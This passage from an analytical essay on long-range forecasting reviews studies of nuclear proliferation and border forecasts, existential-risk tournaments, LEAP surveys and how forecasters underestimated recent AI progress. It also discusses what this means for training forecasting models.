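| Borders | 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over all three horizons, proliferation experts had an average score of 0.034 and non-experts 0.057, where lower is better. On questions about borders, experts did slightly worse than non-experts (0.097 against 0.092), but the difference was not significant.

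The proliferation experts' advantage came almost entirely from discrimination. The miscalibration part of the Brier score was only 0.002 or 0.003 in every group, a typical gap of about 5 percentage points between forecasts and frequencies. The discrimination part was 0.046 for the proliferation experts, twice the non-experts' 0.023. At 25 years, the experts gave an average probability of 72% to the states that went on to test a weapon and 9% to the others, while the non-experts gave 52% and 13%. When the experts put a state's chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts.

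Errors grew with the horizon on both topics, but 2.5 times faster on borders. The base-rate score rose by 0.08 between 5 and 25 years on both topics, so growing uncertainty does not by itself explain the difference. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) measured discrimination separately in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to three commentators. Discrimination is the chance that an event that happened had received a higher forecast than one that did not, and guessing gives 50%. Between 5 and 25 years, it fell from 98% to 97% for proliferation experts and from 93% to 89% for non-experts. On borders, it fell from 86% to 75%.

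### How much depends on three countries

The proliferation result depends on very few events, which were not independent, since Pakistan's tests followed India's in the same year. The averages and spreads that Tetlock and colleagues report imply that about half of the experts' advantage at 25 years came from their higher forecasts for India, Pakistan and North Korea. The rest came from lower forecasts for states that never tested a weapon, such as Saudi Arabia, where the average forecast was 6% among experts and 14% among non-experts.

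The study's statistical test makes the evidence look stronger than it is. It compares experts with non-experts on 126 combinations of suspect, year and horizon, and finds an effect size of 0.40 (the average gap in score divided by the spread of those gaps). If the 126 comparisons were independent, chance would almost never produce a gap this large, but the same 23 suspects appear up to six times each. If each suspect counted only once and the effect size stayed the same, the result would fall just short of the usual threshold for significance. The border questions also overlap, since at least eight of them concerned Russia and one of its neighbours.

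The answer scale was also too coarse for improbable events. Participants could choose only multiples of 10%, and the researchers told them to answer zero if a probability seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. An answer of zero could mean 4% or one in a million, so the low calibration error doesn't show whether anyone can tell a small risk from a negligible one.

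The researchers chose slow-moving topics to give forecasters a fair chance, and they call their questions "a deliberately biased sample". They note in their reply that if every state had been as hard to forecast as Iran, expertise would have been worth almost nothing.

### Scoring other histories

Tetlock and colleagues tested how far their results depended on luck by rescoring the forecasts against different outcomes. Of the outcomes that did not happen, they considered only an Iranian bomb reasonably plausible. On average, experts had given it a 52% chance over 25 years and non-experts 46%. If Iran had become a nuclear power after 2008, the effect size would have risen slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had followed, it would have fallen to 0.36. Successful secessions by Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan would not have given border experts a significant advantage or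 disadvantage.

The forecasts of nuclear war are much more sensitive to such changes. In 1997, proliferation experts gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10 years and an 11% chance within 25. Non-experts said 13% and 18%. Since no such attack happened, the experts scored better.

| History | Experts' Brier score | Non-experts' Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No nuclear war by 2022 (what happened) | 0.01 | 0.06 |
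| Nuclear war between 1997 and 2007 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Nuclear war between 2007 and 2022 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

It is hard to know how much credit the experts deserve, because even if the true risk had been 5% a year, the world would have had a 28% chance of getting through those 25 years without a nuclear war. A model trained on this history would have received the highest reward for calling nuclear war impossible. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the log score for such questions, but a forecast of zero still gets the best log score as long as the event doesn't happen.

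Experts and non-experts almost agreed on the longer forecasts, so the experts' better record doesn't help with those either. Experts put the chance of nuclear war at 29% within 50 years and 40% within 100, and non-experts put it at 30% and 42%.

### Why most old forecasts cannot be scored

In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser looked for more long-range forecasts to evaluate for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. His review, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, concludes that past exercises offer little to learn from. Many forecasts were too vague. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without defining "reliable". Others were precise but hard to check. One from 1980 predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the available sources had no figures for that exact year.

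Forecasters also rarely stated their confidence in numbers, so nobody can check their calibration. Most exercises lacked a simple baseline, such as extending the existing trend, to show how hard the questions were. Many forecasters had little reason to try hard, since nobody planned to check their answers.

Open Philanthropy also commissioned a larger study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018). It covered 769 forecasts, each made at least ten years ahead, from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000. Subjects included technology, population, energy and the economy. Mullins could establish what had happened for only 435 forecasts. Economic forecasts were the least accurate, and forecasts based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion. Forecasts made more than 20 years ahead were about as accurate as those made ten years ahead.

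That last result is less encouraging than it sounds, because Mullins counted a forecast as correct if its date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast period. This allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast but nine years on a thirty-year one, so the success rates could be equal even if long-range forecasts had much larger errors.

Muehlhauser also found that the analysis wrongly treats every forecast as a prediction of when something will first happen. A 1978 forecast said that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The actual figure was fairly close, at 58.5%, but the analysis counted the forecast as a failure because the share had already reached 55% in 1985. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

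Studies limited to technology give a somewhat clearer picture. Fye (2013) found that forecasts were more accurate when they had shorter horizons or used quantitative methods. Albright (2002) judged forecasts made in 1967 about the year 2000. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright attributes this to the steady trends of rising capability and falling cost that computing already had in 1967, which forecasters could extend.

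### Why distant questions can look easier

Forecasting platforms have far more data, though over shorter periods. niplav's *Range and Forecasting Accuracy* analysed about 45,000 forecasts each from Metaculus and PredictionBook, a site where hobbyists record predictions. Forecasts made longer before resolution were slightly more accurate on PredictionBook and slightly less accurate on Metaculus, but both correlations were close to zero (0.02 in size).

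But when niplav compared forecasts on the same question, those made closer to resolution were generally more accurate on both sites. The overall averages don't show this because people ask different questions about the distant future, an example of Simpson's paradox. The following invented numbers show how it works.

| | Brier score, short horizon | Brier score, long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Close elections | 0.20 | 0.24 |
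| Steady trends, such as population growth | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Average, if 90% of short-range forecasts are about elections and 90% of long-range ones about trends | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Forecasts of both kinds get worse with time, yet the average error falls by almost half.

Open Philanthropy may have seen the same effect in its predictions about grants, such as whether an organisation would hire enough staff. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, examined 743 of these predictions and found no clear relationship between horizon and accuracy. Prieto suggests that staff avoided long-range questions that looked too hard. Only 13% of all Open Philanthropy's predictions had a horizon of four years or more. The person who made a prediction usually also judged whether it had come true.

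A fair test therefore compares the same questions at different horizons. The study of proliferation and borders does this because participants gave forecasts for the same states over all three periods. Muehlhauser also reports unpublished data from the Good Judgment Project. About 375 days before questions closed, ordinary forecasters did roughly no better than chance. Superforecasters did much better than chance and were about as accurate as at 125 days. These results are encouraging for horizons of up to a year, but they are weak evidence about horizons of decades.

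The platform data also cannot show how far ahead forecasts become useless. When niplav fitted two plausible curves to the Metaculus forecasts, one implied that they would be close to random guesses after 3.6 years and the other after 75 days. The longest-range forecasts in the data were made less than four years ahead on Metaculus and about ten years ahead on PredictionBook.

### Sceptics and meliorists

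In the dispute over long-range political forecasting, Tetlock and colleagues call the two sides radical sceptics and moderate meliorists. Sceptics think such forecasting is futile, because small accidents can change the course of history and nobody can measure the present precisely enough to foresee them. People's ability to predict human affairs is "impressive only in its mediocrity", according to an essay in Cato Unbound. Meliorists accept that accuracy usually declines the further ahead people forecast, but expect it to decline slowly in some areas.

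Tetlock used to be closer to the sceptics. In a 2015 book, he wrote that experts' accuracy in his earlier research had "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser checked the figures and found a smaller decline than this phrase suggests. Experts' forecasts explained about 16% of the variation in outcomes one or two years ahead, and about 13% at longer horizons, mostly three to five years.

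The proliferation results are a problem for the strongest form of scepticism. Experts did better whether Tetlock and colleagues counted as hard cases only the three states that tested weapons, those three plus Iran, or those three plus Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya. This counts against the objection that the questions were easy because any newspaper reader could rule out a Swedish bomb. The objection that proliferation was a lucky choice of topic is harder to answer, because on borders expertise did not help and 25-year forecasts were only slightly better than the base rate.

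Several explanations for the difference are plausible. Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, argues that proliferation is technical enough for outsiders to miss important facts and overestimate how easy it is to build a bomb. The political scientist Daniel Treisman, another of the commentators, suggests that expertise helps when causes are moderately regular, because non-experts can also forecast well when causes are very regular, and nobody can when they are too irregular. Building a nuclear weapon requires certain technical steps, whereas borders can change in many unrelated ways. These explanations came after the results, so researchers need to test them on new topics.

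Tetlock and colleagues propose that sceptics and meliorists commit to predictions before the next study. In their example, sceptics expect expertise to have an effect size of zero beyond five years (standard deviation 0.1), and meliorists expect 0.20 (standard deviation 0.15). If both predictions are bell curves, a new result of 0.40, like the one on proliferation, would be about 800 times as probable under the meliorists' prediction. A result like the one on borders, where experts did worse by 0.08, would be about six times as probable under the sceptics'. The choice of topics could therefore decide the winner, so Tetlock and colleagues suggest that each side nominate questions it expects to be hard for the other.

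Poast raises a different objection, that good theories make conditional forecasts. In 1990, the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to large-scale war, but only if NATO dissolved. NATO expanded instead, so the absence of such a war among the western and central European powers does not refute the prediction. A yes/no score cannot credit a forecaster for understanding what an outcome depends on.

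### What a model could learn from slow questions

The record suggests that a model has most to gain on slow questions about steady trends, such as the cost of computing, and about decisions with a few regular causes. Tetlock and colleagues think that four questions might capture most of what proliferation experts knew:

- Does the state have an active weapons programme?
- Does it believe that its existence is under threat?
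- Could alliances or treaties reassure it?
- Could sanctions, military strikes or economic help make it give up the programme?

A state is a high risk if the first two answers are yes and the last two are no. A language model could probably answer such questions from news and historical sources. There is less to learn about borders, because the causes vary more from case to case.

A model could also improve by averaging several forecasts. In the 1988 and 1997 data, averaging helped most with 25-year forecasts, apparently because much of the disagreement among them was noise. These participants, like people in other studies, usually underestimated how fast risk accumulates, an error that the formula for compounding yearly risks would correct.

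But there are very few outcomes to learn from. The two topics provide 82 questions, whose answers depend on only 12 distinct events (three nuclear tests and nine border changes). The projects that trained models on world events used at least a thousand questions each. Going further back in time wouldn't help much with proliferation, since only nine states had nuclear weapons in 2023.

With so few outcomes, developers would have to rely on skill learned from faster questions. The study offers some support for this. The proliferation experts were already more accurate than the non-experts at five years, and their accuracy then declined more slowly. This suggests that an early advantage can last, but the study compares only two groups on one topic, and the more accurate group already understood the subject.

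Developers could test a model on the 61 questions from 1997 and compare it with the people who answered them, but the model's training text would have to end before those people made their forecasts. Even the historical model limited to text up to 1999 is too recent, because it could have read about the Indian and Pakistani tests. With a suitable model, the proliferation half of the comparison would still depend on two countries, Pakistan and North Korea.

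## Forecasts of AI progress and existential risk

Tetlock and colleagues could score their proliferation forecasts against three nuclear tests, but if humans went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Researchers can still ask the same people about extinction and about events that resolve within a few years, then check whether those who forecast the near-term events more accurately hold different views on extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute began its largest study of this kind in 2022 and published the first accuracy results in 2025.

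### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were about half superforecasters and half experts, and its 172 questions covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Participants forecast first alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the organisers rewarded both accuracy and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

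Prizes for accuracy don't work on distant questions. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and good proxies are hard to find. A correct forecast of extinction also can't be rewarded, since no one would be left to receive the prize. For the long-range questions, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting one another's forecasts.

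Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. In the results introduced in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They argue that this would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing faint clues about the distant future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their opinions when the outcome is less likely to embarrass them. As support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and overestimated how worried other people were.

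The first of these patterns also has an innocent explanation, since someone who expects dangerous AI around 2060 should give a low probability for 2030 and a high one for 2100. The second is harder to excuse because participants had an incentive to predict one another correctly. Some of the disagreement may also have come from participants using different reference classes, a difference that discussion cannot settle, as Davidson's wide range for AGI suggests. The institute's later adversarial collaboration also hardly changed either side's views.

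### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the tournament's 3rd percentile.

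The two groups' averages were similar, but their mistakes differed. Both overestimated progress in green technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, but the experts came closer because here too they expected faster change than the superforecasters did.

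Individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm.

The institute attributes the algorithms' success partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about slow-moving quantities or improbable events that did not happen. The algorithms' record is therefore a poor guide to how well they would forecast catastrophes. Sempere points out in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool* that predicting no change works well until something changes. Similarly, the lowest forecasts of nuclear war scored best because no war happened.

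### Accuracy and beliefs about risk

The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their forecasts of long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. These scores therefore give no basis for deciding whether 3% or 0.38% is the more credible estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI.

The result is much weaker evidence that short-range skill is useless at long range. With only 38 questions, some of which depend on the same developments, a person's score is a rough measure of skill. Suppose that lasting skill accounts for a fifth of the variance in scores and luck for the rest. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and beliefs about risk would then appear as

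0.3 × √0.2 = 0.13,

and a study of 169 people would find it statistically significant only about 40% of the time. Most participants were also good forecasters to begin with, and a narrow range of skill makes any relationship harder to detect.

A correlation can also miss skill that carries over perfectly. For example, the true risk might be 1%, with skilled forecasters all saying about 1% and unskilled ones equally likely to say 0.1% or 10%. The typical forecast would then be similar at every level of accuracy, but the skilled forecasters would agree with one another far more. Researchers could look for this pattern by comparing the spread of forecasts among the most and least accurate participants.

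Forecasters with good short-range records may not agree closely about AI. Sempere's forecasting group, Samotsvety, expects more transformative change from AI than the tournament's superforecasters did, although both groups have such records. Sempere suggests that short-range forecasters may learn habits that fail over decades, such as assuming that things will change more slowly than people think.

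The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Faster than forecasters expected

The tournament's clearest errors were about AI. The table shows the probabilities that each group gave to four outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
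| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Participants made these forecasts before the release of ChatGPT, but later forecasters also underestimated progress. Much of the newer evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in 2025 in *Introducing LEAP*. The institute regularly questions more than 330 experts, 60 superforecasters and a large sample of the public.

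In late 2025, the median expert in a Forecasting Research Institute survey expected AI to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, five years early. A commenter on the post noted that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems, so luck may have helped.

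The next spring, LEAP asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median answer was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, before the survey closed, METR had already published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Panellists also misjudged AI's progress at forecasting. In a LEAP survey from February 2026, discussed in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters expected AI to beat their benchmark score by 2028, and experts expected it to do so by 2030. The leading systems had matched that score by July.

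Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern over 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. Todd had expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. That forecast was more optimistic than most, but the score had reached 94% by September 2026. Leaders of AI companies were the main exception, and they were only slightly too optimistic.

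People who follow AI closely have sometimes done better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined the forecasts of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were slightly too high on one programming test and too low on tests of hacking and computer use. Their largest error was on the combined annualised revenue of three AI companies, which they forecast at $16 billion but which reached $30.4 billion. Here too, people who expected such machines by 2030 made short-range forecasts about as accurate as those of people who expected them later.

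### The Millennium Prize Problems

The biggest surprises came in mathematics. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem of this kind in about 2054. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year.

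On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe the flow of fluids. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). In November, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) identifies him as an Anthropic employee. Before the proof, Metaculus forecasters expected one in about 2035, and as recently as July they had expected it in the 2040s. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that many of them do not update their forecasts continuously, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than their forecasts showed.

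Claude's own forecast was no better. Mowshowitz describes an exchange in which Claude, asked about the chance of a proof within 40 days, answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Claude later said its main mistake was ignoring the possibility that someone was asking because the proof already existed. A forecaster that treats being asked a question as evidence about the answer would have done better here, but the same habit inflates scores in backtests whose questions come from later news.

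Whether such forecasts count as errors depends on the resolution criteria. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked when AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Problem, and the panel gave chances of about 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he lowered his forecast for 2027 to 2%. The question requires recognition by the Clay Institute, which waits at least two years after publication. A proof from late 2026 cannot qualify before late 2028, so the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve no. Mayland's 2% will earn an excellent score, although AI solved these problems more than a year before the deadline. A model trained on that answer could learn that AI progress is slow, when it should learn to read the resolution criteria.

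### One error or many?

Many of the misses may have the same cause, which would make the long list weaker evidence of bias than it looks. If the four AI outcomes in the tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would occur, and the experts' figures about 2 in 1,000. The outcomes would then favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But a single development, such as unexpectedly fast progress in language models, could have produced all four. In that extreme case, the chance of all four would be that of the least likely one, 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts, and the outcomes would favour the experts by less than 4 to 1. The true ratio is probably closer to 4 to 1 than to 65 to 1, because all four outcomes measure the abilities of similar models.

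These ratios matter if the accuracy of a group's AI forecasts indicates how far to trust its extinction forecasts. Someone who began by trusting both groups equally would average their estimates and get a 1.7% risk of AI extinction. Updating by 4 to 1 would raise the average to about 2.5%, and updating by 65 to 1 would raise it to 3.0%. But this calculation assumes that the group that predicts test scores better also predicts extinction better, which nobody has shown.

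Todd's explanation also points to a shared cause for the errors. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, so they were too low when the new trend continued.

A single cause does not fully excuse the low forecasts, because forecasters had time to correct the mistake. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, LEAP's experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040, the superforecasters by about twice as much. Even if we count only one error for each year since 2022, unbiased forecasters would have a 1 in 16 chance of being too low four years in a row. This suggests bias but does not prove it, and Alexander reports that some experts doubt there is a problem at all.

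The errors also went in different directions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found that forecasters underestimated test scores but overestimated computing power and the number of publications. Epoch AI's respondents expected public concern about AI to grow much more than it did. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed an older survey of 352 AI researchers and judged their forecasts of 32 milestones "just right" overall.

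A forecaster who raised every AI-related probability would therefore make new mistakes. Traders may have made this kind of mistake after the Riemann proof, when the market price for resolving P versus NP (another Millennium Problem) before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within about a week. Mowshowitz considers the old price too low and the jump an overreaction. A developer who trains a model on hundreds of AI questions from 2025 and 2026 runs the same risk, because most of those questions cover one period of unusually fast progress.

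### Forecasts of AI catastrophe

In May and June 2026, LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

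| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Underestimating AI progress can therefore lead to underestimating the risk. If these were the only two scenarios, someone who raised their probability of rapid progress from 25% to 75% would raise their estimate of the risk by 2100 from 4% to 8%. But even going from certainty of slow progress to certainty of rapid progress would multiply the estimate by only five, less than the eightfold gap between experts' and superforecasters' 2022 forecasts of extinction.

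Combining the two rows requires a probability of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that a widely quoted LEAP figure of 23% came from asking what percentage of panellists in 2030 would choose "rapid" as the best description of events, which is different from asking how likely rapid progress is. Someone who gives rapid progress a 30% chance, and expects the panel to be nearly unanimous either way, might answer 5%, the share they think most likely. The institute has since corrected its report.

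Forecasts of AI risk by AI systems are scarce. One such forecast, the 0.47% estimate for 2030 on the institute's dashboard, lies between the LEAP experts' figures for slow and rapid progress. It only weakly supports either figure, since the models may have learned from published human forecasts and the definitions of catastrophe may differ. The risk also depends on how governments and companies respond to AI. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that even people with excellent records of forecasting AI's technical progress have done worse on politics and culture.

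Smaller disasters may provide earlier feedback. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups thought there is a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031, which implies a roughly 16% to 18% chance by then. The superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts here, so general optimism about AI cannot explain why they gave extinction such a low probability in 2022. The groups may differ more over whether a disaster could grow until it threatened everyone, and an accident that kills 50 people would provide little evidence about that.
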